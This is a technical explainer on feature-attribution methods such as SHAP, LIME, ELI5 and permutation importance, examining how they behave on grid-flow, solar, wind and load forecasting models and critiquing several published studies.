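**TreeSHAP** is exact and fast but works only on tree-based models. For a single set of known inputs, the calculation moves down each tree, taking the matching branch when a question's answer is known and otherwise taking both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for M inputs and T trees with up to L leaves each. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to process all the sets in one pass by tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf. This makes the time proportional to T × L × D², where D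 is the depth of the trees. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs, the factor 2^100 becomes 100, and one explanation took 0.08 seconds. This speed let Khan and colleagues explain all 3,609 hours of their test year.

Even exact SHAP values depend on the background data. The SHAP library offers the version just described, which uses the training counts stored in the trees, and an "interventional" version, which fills in unknown inputs from a background dataset. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, and running time grows in proportion to their number. By default, the library now uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the stored counts otherwise, so two analysts with the same model could get different attributions if only one supplies that data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a reason to prefer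 the interventional version, whose results depend only on what the model predicts and not on how its trees are arranged.

**DeepSHAP** and **GradientSHAP** are approximate methods for neural networks. DeepSHAP works backwards from the output, dividing each layer's change from the background among the units that feed it. It takes longer with more background rows, and the error in the baseline shrinks only with the square root of their number, so ten times as many rows cut it by a factor of about three. According to the SHAP documentation, 100 rows give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one. GradientSHAP picks random points between background cases and the case in question and averages the model's slopes there. It uses 200 points by default, so its attributions may not quite add up to the difference from the baseline, but the documentation confirms that they converge on it as the number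 of points grows.

| Algorithm | Works on | Exact? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any model | Only if it runs every set | Sets sampled × background rows |
| TreeSHAP | Tree-based models | Yes, for the chosen background | Trees × leaves × depth², or background rows |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | No | Background rows |
| GradientSHAP | Differentiable models | No | Random points sampled |

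There is little reason to use anything but TreeSHAP for a tree ensemble. KernelSHAP is for models that the user can query but not inspect.

### Recovering the PTDFs

The PTDFs of the nine-bus grid follow from its layout. Six of its lines form a ring, which generator 3 feeds at bus 6 and generator 1 at bus 4. Power travelling between two points on a ring divides between the two routes in inverse proportion to their reactance, which is a line's opposition to changes in alternating current. The reactances in PETSc's file add up to 0.262 along the route through bus 5 and 0.419 along the other, so the share of power passing through bus 5 is 0.419 / 0.681 ≈ 0.615. This is the size of generator 3's PTDF for line 4-5.

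Hamilton and colleagues asked whether SHAP would lead back to these numbers. An attribution in a linear model is the weight times the distance from the average, so its rate of change as the input changes is the weight itself, whatever the baseline. For a line flow, that weight is the PTDF. Because an XGBoost model's output moves in steps, its exact rate of change is zero almost everywhere. They therefore estimated an overall slope. They computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP for a large set of scenarios, added up the two attributions in each, and fitted the totals by least squares to the outputs of generators 2 and 3. They repeated this for all nine lines:

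| Lines | Generator 2, true | Generator 2, from SHAP | Generator 3, true | Generator 3, from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4 | −1.0000 | −0.9999 | −1.0000 | −0.9999 |
| 4-5 and 5-6 | −0.3613 | −0.3613 | −0.6152 | −0.6151 |
| 3-6 | 0 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| 6-7 and 7-8 | −0.3613 | −0.3613 | 0.3848 | 0.3848 |
| 8-2 | −1.0000 | −1.0000 | 0 | 0.0000 |
| 8-9 and 9-4 | 0.6387 | 0.6386 | 0.3848 | 0.3848 |

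No value is off by more than 0.0001. By local accuracy, the two attributions always add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so fitting their total amounts to fitting the model's predictions. The table therefore confirms that XGBoost learned the physics, but not that SHAP divided the flow correctly between the generators. Any division with the right total would have fit equally well, including one that gave everything to generator 2.

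A better test would fit each generator's attribution to that generator's own output. This would be easy because Hamilton and colleagues put their scenarios online. Both attributions in the worked case already match the linear formula with plausible average outputs. Their plot of all the scenarios also shows each generator's attribution falling as its output rises, with a wider spread for generator 3, as expected from the PTDFs.

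It is uncertain how far the result carries over to a real grid. The DC power flow is linear by construction, but under the full alternating-current equations the effect of an extra megawatt varies with the state of the grid, so there is no single slope to recover. Demand stayed at 315 MW in every scenario, while in practice it changes all day and would be an input itself. The two inputs were also independent. Hamilton and colleagues left generator 1 out of the model because its output follows from the other two. If they had included it, the model could have made the same predictions from different combinations of the three, and the attributions would have depended on which combination it learned.

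## ELI5, and one solar forecast explained by all three tools

ELI5 explains a tree ensemble's prediction with Saabas's shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues proved inconsistent. The shortcut follows the case down each tree and, at each split, credits the change in the average prediction to the input tested there. ELI5 also does several other calculations, so "ELI5 results" in a study may come from any of them.

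### Four calculations in one package

The table follows the description on the Python Package Index page for ELI5:

| Task | Result | Scope | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a model's weights | Coefficients of a linear model, or importance scores from a tree ensemble | Global | Linear and tree-based |
| Explain a prediction | A contribution for each input | Local | Linear and tree-based |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling an input | Global | Any |
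| Explain a text | LIME coefficients for the words | Local | Any text classifier |

ELI5 can explain single predictions of neural networks built with the Keras library only if they classify images, so this feature doesn't work for load forecasting. ELI5 also has LIME utilities for data other than text, but its developers label them experimental.

The importance scores in the first row should be read with some caution. For XGBoost, ELI5 shows gain by default, which measures how much the questions about an input reduced the error in training. Lundberg and colleagues found that gain is as inconsistent as the shortcut. In their modified tree, cough matters more than fever, but gain ranks fever first. Of the four global measures they compared, only permutation importance and the average size of the SHAP values put cough first.

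For a linear model, the contribution in ELI5's source code is the coefficient times the input's value. The starting point is then the model's constant term, not its average prediction. If an engineer had fitted the flow on line 4-5 by linear regression, ELI5 would explain the familiar case as

140.3 − 5.4 (generator 2) − 164.8 (generator 3) = −29.9 MW

SHAP gives these same numbers when both generators are at zero in the background. If the engineer later replaced the regression with a random forest that predicts the same flows, ELI5 would start from the average flow of about −102 MW instead. Generator 2's contribution would change from −5 to roughly +80 MW, even though the grid and the forecast would be the same.

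The current version of ELI5 is 0.16.0. Its changelog dates the release 20 April 2024, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025, because the previous version is dated 6 April 2025 and the package index depscope.dev records the last code change on 20 April 2025. According to the directory entry *eli5* on Ecosyste.ms, the project now belongs to a volunteer organisation called eli5-org and was previously developed under the name TeamHG-Memex with support from the company Hyperion Gray. Mikhail Korobov and Konstantin Lopuhin wrote about three quarters of the recorded code changes, and two people maintain the package. No release came out between May 2022 and March 2025. A grid company that wants to build ELI5 into a control-room system should therefore check that it still works with the company's version of each modelling library.

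### Following the decision path

A tree might predict an 80% risk of a line overload if demand is high and wind output is low, and 0% otherwise. If the four combinations of demand and wind are equally common, this is the fever-and-cough tree with different labels.

For an hour with high demand and low wind, a tree that asks about demand first goes from an average of 20% to 40% at that question, and to 80% when it asks about wind. A tree that asks about wind first goes through the same averages, but the inputs trade places:

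| | Demand | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions, demand first | +20 | +40 |
| Path contributions, wind first | +40 | +20 |
| Shapley values, either tree | +30 | +30 |

The two trees give the same prediction for every possible hour, but the first explanation would lead an operator to think mainly about wind, and the second mainly about demand. Training puts the question that reduces the error most at the top. The company gets one tree or the other almost by chance, because the two questions are equally good here and a slightly different sample of past hours could reverse their order.

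An ensemble reduces this effect. For a random forest, ELI5 averages the contributions over the trees. For gradient boosting, it scales each tree's contributions by the learning rate, the factor by which boosting shrinks every tree, and adds them up. In a forest of 50 trees, half of which split on demand first, the contributions are 30 and 30, the same as the Shapley values. If 40 of the 50 split on demand first, they are 24 for demand and 36 for wind. Real forests are likely to be lopsided in this way, because an input that predicts well tends to be near the top of most trees. In a solar forest that input would be irradiance, and the hour would get more of the credit for effects that depend on both.

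The order matters much less when the inputs are independent and their effects add up. Both hold for line 4-5, so a random forest's path contributions there would be close to SHAP's +82.6 and −10.2 whichever generator the trees tested first. The methods therefore differ most under joint conditions such as high demand with low wind, which are often the ones that worry operators most.

Path contributions need no background data, and they come out the same on every run because the calculation uses no random sampling. They are also quick, since ELI5 follows only one path per tree. Speed was a better reason to use them before TreeSHAP, which is also fast and gives the same answer for both overload trees.

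### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one input no longer carries information. ELI5's *Permutation Importance* explains that deleting the input and retraining would be slow and would measure what matters in the dataset, not what matters to the model the company uses. ELI5 instead shuffles the input's column, so each case receives the value from some other case. Each value is still realistic on its own, but it no longer gives information about the case it is attached to.

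scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, defines the importance of input j as

importance of j = s − (1/K) × (s1 + s2 + … + sK)

Here s is the model's score on the intact data, and s1 to sK are its scores after K separate shuffles of column j. Any score works if higher means better, so a forecaster can use the average error with a minus sign.

Suppose again that the nine-bus model matches the linear formula exactly. Two outputs drawn at random between 0 and 500 MW differ by 167 MW on average, so shuffling generator 3's output causes an average error of 0.6152 × 167 ≈ 103 MW, and shuffling generator 2's causes 0.3613 × 167 ≈ 60 MW. These errors are the importances, because the model's error before shuffling was zero.

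Generator 3 ranks first, as it did when Hamilton and colleagues averaged SHAP values over all the scenarios. For the single case with generator 2 at 15.0 MW, SHAP ranked generator 2 first by a wide margin. Permutation importance gives one number per input for the whole dataset, so it can't show how the ranking changes from case to case. It can help an engineer decide which measurements a forecasting model needs, but it can't explain an individual forecast.

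The score should be calculated on data not used to train the model. On the training data, it still shows what the model relies on, but not which inputs help it to predict new cases. ELI5's documentation also warns about inputs that carry the same information. If a model uses several such inputs equally, shuffling one of them may barely worsen its predictions, because the model still has the others. All of them can then get a low importance, and someone who removes every input below a threshold may remove them all.

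### One solar forest and three tools

Kuzlu and colleagues used all three tools on a solar forecast. Their data came from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 and paired hourly solar output with weather forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, from April 2012 to July 2014. The model's 13 inputs were the hour of the day and 12 weather variables, including solar radiation at the surface, cloud cover, humidity and wind. Four of the weather variables were running totals over the day, which the researchers converted into hourly averages.

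Kuzlu and colleagues trained a random forest of 50 trees on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 7.23%, presumably of the plant's capacity. They call this a decent result, but they do not compare it with a simple rule such as "the same as yesterday" or say whether the test hours came after the training hours. If they picked the test hours at random, many would be next to training hours with nearly the same weather, and the measured error would be smaller than the error in operation.

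They then explained the forecasts for the sixth, seventh and eighth hours of one day. The plant was producing more than 70% of its capacity in all three hours, so these are probably not early-morning hours in local time. (The competition's solar farms are in Australia, while its timestamps appear to be in Coordinated Universal Time.)

All three tools ranked solar radiation at the surface first, the hour second, and net solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere third. For the seventh hour, ELI5 attributed +0.474 to surface solar radiation and −0.051 to thermal radiation from the sky. The forecast was 0.677, so the baseline and the other 11 inputs together account for the remaining 0.254. LIME and SHAP also gave thermal radiation a negative contribution for that hour, which is physically plausible because a cloudy or humid sky sends more thermal radiation to the ground.

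All three tools rank solar radiation first, which is reassuring but not very informative. A solar plant's output depends so heavily on sunlight that a simple correlation, or an engineer with no model, would probably have ranked solar radiation first too. A tool could get this right and still be wrong about everything else. The tools are more likely to differ on the weaker inputs, but Kuzlu and colleagues describe each tool's charts separately and don't measure how well they match.

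The amount of ice in the clouds, one of the weaker inputs, also changes sign. Kuzlu and colleagues describe it as lowering the forecast in one LIME chart and raising it in the chart for the seventh hour. If they used LIME's default bins, this is probably because the coefficient compares the input's present range with its other ranges, so an hour with very little ice cloud would get a positive coefficient even though ice cloud lowers output.

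### Did the tools explain the same forest?

The predictions that the paper gives for the three hours differ from tool to tool:

| Hour | Actual output | Prediction with LIME | Prediction with SHAP | Prediction with ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| 7th | 0.758 | 0.647 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| 8th | 0.712 | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.689 |

A trained random forest always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, and none of the tools changes the model, so the tools seem not to have all explained the same trained forest. This is an inference, since Kuzlu and colleagues do not discuss the differences, but their remark that LIME's results can change slightly "when we train the data again" supports it. Training a forest involves random choices that differ between runs unless the programmer fixes the random seed.

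The predictions in the table may differ because SHAP and ELI5 explained the same forest and LIME a different one. The SHAP predictions all end in zero, as they would if the chart showed only two decimals, and ELI5's predictions round to the same values (0.72, 0.68 and 0.69). The LIME column may also show the surrogate's prediction instead of the forest's, although LIME normally displays the prediction of the model being explained.

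Either way, the LIME and ELI5 predictions at the seventh hour are 0.03 apart, more than half the size of the contribution that ELI5 gives to thermal radiation. If the charts disagreed about an input with a contribution of that size, nobody could tell whether the tools or the forests were responsible. Training the model once, saving it and explaining the saved copy would solve this problem. Patel did this in the 2026 comparison of SHAP and LIME on census data, freezing one random forest before explaining anything. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the same explanation was run again, and the model could not have caused the difference.

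Kuzlu and colleagues also tried to improve the forecast by removing the two inputs that each tool ranked lowest. Removing SHAP's two gave the best result, lowering the error from 7.236% to 7.216%, a difference of 0.02 MW for a 100 MW plant. Two forests trained on identical data could easily differ by that much, and the paper reports no repeated runs, nor a control such as removing two inputs at random. The result suggests that the forest can do without a couple of its inputs, but it does not show that SHAP's ranking is better than the others.

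Their advice on choosing a tool also needs some correction. They are wrong that all three tools must run the original model many times, since ELI5's path method reads the averages stored in the trees instead. They measured LIME as the fastest, at 34.3 milliseconds, and say that SHAP is slow because it checks every combination of inputs. Calculating SHAP values directly from the basic definition does require this, but TreeSHAP, which was available by then, does not.

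The paper is still useful as an early demonstration that the tools run on grid data and give plausible charts, but it cannot show which of them to trust. Later forecasting research has mostly used SHAP, according to the 2025 review of 50 studies, so tests comparing all three on one energy model are harder to find.

### Disagreement about a single model

Even with one frozen model, the tools would not have to agree. Line 4-5 has already produced four explanations of the same prediction, all based on the same linear formula:

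| Explanation | Generator 2 | Generator 3 | Share of ranks matching SHAP | Share of signs matching SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, average scenario as baseline | +82.6 | −10.2 | | |
| LIME, default bins | +90 | −51 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, no bins | −52 | −89 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ELI5, linear regression | −5.4 | −164.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

None of the four explanations contains a mistake. The bottom two, LIME without bins and ELI5, both rank generator 3 first, but LIME describes the effect of adding output, while ELI5 compares the case with a grid in which both generators are idle. Agreement between explanations doesn't show that they are good, since the one closest to SHAP has a surrogate that missed the actual flow by 45 MW.

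The last two columns use measures from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what they count as disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, they report that 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one said that the numbers are not comparable between methods, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

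Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look at the k inputs with the largest attributions:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top k that both explanations include.
- **Rank agreement** counts only the inputs that are also in the same position.
- **Sign agreement** counts only those that have the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires both the same position and the same sign.

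The other two compare how both explanations order a chosen group of inputs. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The other is the share of input pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

They used these measures to compare six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The defendant data has only seven inputs, so KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of them and its results were exact. They also increased LIME's sample size until its explanations stopped changing much, so random variation can explain little of what they found.

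For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several of the people. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which has 20 inputs, and stronger still on the news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Grid models often have more than 20 inputs, so explanations of them may also disagree strongly, although the study included no energy data. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain the tree ensembles, because the other four methods need the slope of the model's output, which a tree doesn't have. Krishna and colleagues did not test ELI5's path contributions.

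On photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods used the same image patches as inputs. They probably agreed because they also treated a missing patch in much the same way, so that only the weights in their linear fits differed. This fits the argument of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many disagreements come from hidden choices of this kind. If two explanations of a load forecast differ, a useful first check is whether they use the same baseline and the same perturbed cases. The disagreement points to a problem in the calculation only if they do.

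The people in the study rarely resolved disagreements this way. In an online survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who met such conflicts in their own work, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

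Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky in a control room. An engineer who expects irradiance to dominate a solar forecast will favour the chart that ranks it first, even when the model has gone wrong and is relying on something else. In that case, the chart that looks odd may be the one worth investigating.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both describe the model poorly. It also can't remove disagreements like those over line 4-5, where the model is already as simple as it can be and the methods measure different things.

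Another option is to measure which explanation is more faithful, as the two survey participants suggested. However, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several such measures for local explanations on tabular data and finds that they also disagree with one another.

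## Inputs that move together, and the credit they share

Generators 2 and 3 vary independently in the nine-bus scenarios, which real grid inputs rarely do. Forecast irradiance, the sun's height above the horizon and temperature all rise in the morning and fall towards evening. Demand at six o'clock is close to demand at five. In the Porto solar data that Khan and colleagues used, the irradiance forecast for an hour has a correlation of 0.96 with the same forecast averaged over the surrounding area. Its correlation with clear-sky irradiance, the sunshine the plant would get without any clouds, is 0.81. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in fixed proportion.)

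LIME and the usual forms of SHAP ignore links between inputs, so LIME's perturbed cases can include full sun at midnight. SHAP can produce similar cases. It takes all the hidden inputs from the same past case, so they are consistent with each other but not necessarily with the known inputs. To work out the effect of knowing that it is midnight, SHAP sets the hour to midnight in every background case and leaves the other inputs unchanged, even if they came from a sunny June noon. No training case looked like that, so the model's prediction there is largely arbitrary, but it still goes into the average from which SHAP calculates the attributions.

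ELI5 calculates path contributions without invented cases, but if two inputs carry the same information, it credits whichever one the trees happened to test.

### Two ways to leave an input out

The independent version of SHAP, also called interventional or marginal, fills in hidden inputs from the background data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version, also called observational, uses only values that fit the known inputs. If the hour is known to be midnight, for example, it fills in a hidden irradiance with zero, the only value that occurs then.

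Two identical inputs show how differently these versions divide the credit. Suppose a solar model receives the same irradiance forecast twice, in columns A and B. The average is 400 watts per square metre, today's value is 100, and each watt per square metre adds 0.05 MW to the forecast. The forecast is therefore 5 MW, against an average of 20 MW, and there are −15 MW to share out. Training could produce any of the three models below, whose forecasts are identical as long as the columns are:

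| Model | Independent, A | Independent, B | Conditional, A | Conditional, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 × A | −15 | 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.025 × A + 0.025 × B | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 0.10 × A − 0.05 × B | −30 | +15 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The independent version's attributions depend on each model's weights. In the last row, it even shows low irradiance raising the solar forecast. The conditional version gives the same answer for all three models. Learning the value of either column also reveals the other, so whichever comes first in the order gets the full −15 MW and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives −7.5 MW each.

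The same thing can happen on the nine-bus grid. If an engineer gave the model generator 1's output as a third input, training could produce either of these formulas for line 4-5, or any blend of them:

flow = 140.3 − 0.361 × PG2 − 0.615 × PG3

flow = −53.5 + 0.615 × PG1 + 0.254 × PG2

Both are correct in every scenario, because the three outputs always add up to 315 MW. In the familiar case, generator 1 produces 32.2 MW, and the 72.4 MW above the baseline divide as follows:

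| Version of SHAP | Formula the model learned | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Uses generators 2 and 3 | 0 | +82.6 | −10.2 |
| Independent | Uses generators 1 and 2 | +130.4 | −58.0 | 0 |
| Conditional | Either | +46.9 | +36.0 | −10.4 |

(The last row adds up to 72.5 because of rounding.) With the independent version, generator 2 either raises the flow by 82.6 MW or lowers it by 58.0 MW, depending on which formula the model happened to learn in training, and no accuracy test could detect the difference. The conditional version gives the same result for every formula. For instance, if only generator 1's output is known, the other two must produce 282.8 MW between them, on average half each, so the average flow is about 2 MW whichever formula the model uses. But the conditional version also gives generator 1 the largest share even if the model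 ignores that generator completely.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree mainly about whether an input that the model ignores should get any credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that it depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the conditional version gave it credit, although the model had never received it. This credit misleads someone who wants to know how the model calculates its answer, but it could help an auditor. For example, a utility that keeps household income out of its theft model might want to know whether the model can still infer income from the remaining inputs.

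Chen and colleagues prefer the independent version for explaining the model itself. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when the independent version supplied the ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the independent version measures the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed, which is how the test changed the inputs.

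They support the conditional version with a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random and simulated a response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that Lasso had dropped. This is stronger evidence than the loan test, since the correct answer did not depend on either definition. A grid company would face a similar problem if it wanted to know which of its sensors carry information about overloads, whether or not its current model uses them.

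Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) make a more general case for the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They kept KernelSHAP's weighted fit but changed how it fills in hidden inputs. When up to three inputs are known, their best method averages the model's predictions over past cases, with more weight on those whose known inputs are close to the present ones. When more are known, too few past cases are close enough, so the method assumes that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution. In a simulation with ten correlated inputs and an XGBoost model, its average attribution error was 0.199, compared with 1.182 for ordinary KernelSHAP.

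The "error" is the distance from the exact conditional values, so the comparison shows that the method approximates those values well, but not that they are the right values to aim for. In the same simulation, TreeSHAP had an error of 1.181, hardly better than KernelSHAP. The version tested uses the training counts stored in the trees, and people had expected it to account for some of the dependence between inputs. An analyst therefore cannot get conditional attributions by running TreeSHAP without background data.

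Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops the conditional version but still describes the choice between the two versions as unsettled because they measure different things. That seems right. An engineer needs the independent version to check what a forecasting model relies on, but the conditional version is better for deciding which measurements are worth collecting. Each chart should be labelled with the version it shows, because the bars look the same.

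### The Porto plant

The effect on a real forecast can be large. Khan and colleagues forecast the output of a 16.32 kW solar plant in Porto. Each forecast used a midnight weather-model run to predict every hour of the following day, 25 to 48 hours ahead. They trained their models on data up to June 2015 and tested them on the next 12 months, so the test covered every season and no test hour fell between two training hours.

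They explained a LightGBM model with 21 inputs, then removed four that were largely redundant: clear-sky irradiance, the area average, the irradiance forecast for a single moment, and the ratio of forecast to clear-sky irradiance. After retraining, the typical error was 11.85% of capacity instead of 11.79%, a difference of about 10 watts. The table shows the average size of the SHAP attributions, in kW:

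| Input | All 21 inputs | Four removed |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiance forecast, hourly average | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Clear-sky irradiance | 0.55 | removed |
| Low cloud | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Time of year | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Solar elevation | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Output at the same hour two days earlier | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Solar elevation, the sun's height above the horizon, went from a minor input to the second most important. Clear-sky irradiance and solar elevation both indicate how sunny an hour could be, so the model can rely on either, and SHAP credits whichever one the model uses. As Khan and colleagues point out, a statement such as "clear-sky irradiance is the second most important driver of solar output" is therefore about one fitted model.

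Two common checks would have missed this. Khan and colleagues retrained the model on five periods, each longer than the last, and compared the SHAP rankings on the same test hours. The mean Kendall's tau was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. Roughly 19 out of 20 pairs of inputs kept their order, and the top three inputs were the same every time. The periods overlapped heavily, so some agreement was expected. More importantly, the set of inputs never changed, so the comparison could not show how much the ranking depends on which inputs the developer chose.

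Permutation importance did not reveal the problem either. It ranked the same three inputs highest and gave solar elevation only 0.02 kW in the full model, because shuffling solar elevation adds little error while the model still has clear-sky irradiance.

The evidence comes from one small plant and one type of model, and the most important input was hardly affected. Another site might show a smaller shift. But nearly every solar forecast uses several inputs that all follow the sun, which is what caused the shift here.

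### Estimating output and forecasting it

Khan and colleagues also distinguish between two tasks that papers often call forecasting. An estimation model calculates a plant's output from the weather measured at the same time. It can fill gaps in records or reveal a plant that is underperforming, but it can't help operators plan tomorrow's reserves because it needs weather measurements that don't exist yet. A forecasting model uses only information available when the forecast is issued.

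An estimation model uses measured irradiance, so it only has to learn how the panels turn sunlight into power. A forecasting model also has to learn how reliable the weather forecast is, and its attributions mix the two. In Porto, low forecast irradiance pulled the prediction down less when the weather model also forecast heavy cloud. The way panels work doesn't seem to explain this. Khan and colleagues suggest that the forecasting model may be correcting a weather forecast that tends to underestimate irradiance in such conditions.

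An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated the daily output of a rooftop plant in Malaysia from that day's weather, and SHAP ranked irradiance and temperature as the most influential inputs. In Porto, temperature's average attribution was only 0.10 to 0.19 kW, depending on the season. The difference in task may explain only part of the gap, because the climates and the other inputs differed too. Still, an operator can't apply the ranking from one kind of model to the other.

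Even an accurate explanation of the model may not help operators spot a bad forecast. In overcast hours, the Porto model's forecasts were 1.65 kW too high on average, partly because Khan and colleagues selected those hours by their low output. If the weather model misses a bank of cloud, SHAP will show high forecast irradiance raising the prediction, which is true of the model but doesn't show that the irradiance forecast is wrong.

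### When every past hour is an input

Demand forecasts make the problem of correlated inputs much larger. A model that reads the past week's load hour by hour has 168 load inputs, each nearly equal to its neighbours. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that forecasts the next week's load from the past week's load, the calendar and the weather. It has 2,184 inputs, counting each hour of each quantity separately. A standard SHAP method that samples ten random orderings of the inputs, each run forwards and backwards, needs about 4.4 million predictions to explain one forecast. Many of these predictions use impossible weeks, in which Monday midnight is followed by Friday noon or a winter's day reaches 30 °C.

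Hertel and colleagues avoid filling in hidden inputs. Their model, SHAPformer, is a Transformer, a neural network that combines information from different hours using weights called attention. An hour with zero attention weight contributes nothing to the rest of the network. During training, they randomly hid each group of inputs half of the time, so the model learned to forecast from incomplete information. SHAP requires predictions from only some of the inputs, which they can get directly by hiding the others and running the model.

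They also combined the inputs into 13 groups, one for each of the seven past days of load and one each for the hour, weekday, month, holidays, temperature and precipitation. This is few enough to run every combination. On five years of load data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, one explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for the standard method. The typical forecast error was 266 MW, against 263 MW for an ordinary Transformer and 387 MW for XGBoost. Training, however, took more than ten times as long as for the ordinary Transformer.

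The explanations changed as well. SHAPformer relied most on past load, followed by the weekday and the hour. For the ordinary Transformer, the standard SHAP method ranked the hour and the weekday first and gave past load much less credit. The impossible weeks could have distorted the standard explanation, or the two models could rely on different inputs. A third method, which shifted whole weekly calendars and inserted whole days of real load instead of single hours, agreed with the standard one about the ordinary Transformer. However, it still combined load and calendar without checking that they matched, so its agreement doesn't rule out either cause.

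Hertel and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data, where they could calculate the correct attributions from the process that generated the load. SHAPformer came close, except that it underestimated the effect of the month, while the other methods were further off. However, the "correct" attributions are conditional, meaning that they take the correlations between inputs into account. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that SHAPformer is still true to both the model and the data, because training with hidden inputs makes the model itself spread its reliance over correlated inputs. This argument is convincing for a company building a new model, but it doesn't help with an existing model trained only on complete inputs, which may behave arbitrarily when some of them are hidden.

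The temperature and precipitation inputs for the coming week came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, not from forecasts. By Khan and colleagues' distinction, the model was therefore partly estimating. A control room would have to use week-ahead forecasts, which would probably make temperature a less reliable guide and could change its attributions.

In *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, Southam, Fan and Li (2026) kept the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent and applied it to wind power. Their neural network uses data from the past 48 hours at one of 11 sites in four US states to forecast output for each of the next 24 hours. GradientSHAP gives every past hour a separate attribution for every future hour, which makes 1,152 numbers for each measured quantity. They designed heatmaps to display these numbers, but concede that reading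 the heatmaps takes considerable expertise.

Southam and colleagues found that the latest power reading was the main influence on roughly the first seven hours of the forecast. After that, the most important input was the site's identification number, which lets the model learn what is typical of each site. Readings from earlier hours contributed almost nothing. This pattern is plausible for a model without weather forecasts, because once the latest reading is out of date, the site's usual behaviour is the best guide left. They recommend the site number as a core input for wind forecasts, but it might matter less in a model that receives weather forecasts, which Khan and colleagues describe as the main source of forecast skill beyond about six hours.

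The site number's attributions are also less certain than the others. GradientSHAP multiplies the slope of the model's output by the input's distance from a background value, and a site number has no meaningful slope. The library first gave it an attribution of zero. Southam and colleagues fixed this by adding up the slopes for the list of numbers the network uses to represent each site. If the calculation then multiplies by the difference between two site numbers, the result depends on the order in which someone numbered the sites. Their results are consistent with this, since sites 0 and 10, at the ends of the numbering, had the highest values and sites 4, 5 and 6, in the middle, had low ones. Real differences between the sites could produce the same pattern, but renumbering the sites and repeating the analysis would show whether the numbering caused it.

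### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add up the attributions of inputs that carry the same information. In the example with two irradiance columns, A and B together get −15 MW in all three models, with either version of SHAP. For Porto, an operator's chart could show one bar for all the inputs that follow the sun. The operator would no longer see which of those inputs the model used, but that detail was partly arbitrary. The attributions must be added with their signs, hour by hour, before their absolute values are averaged. Otherwise, +15 and −30 would count as 45 instead of 15.

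Aas and colleagues suggest automatically grouping the inputs with the strongest rank correlations. In a model of mortgage defaults, this turned 28 inputs into 12 groups. Someone still has to choose how many groups to allow, and summing the attributions within each group does not undo the effect of impossible input combinations. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional method and lowered it most according to ordinary KernelSHAP.

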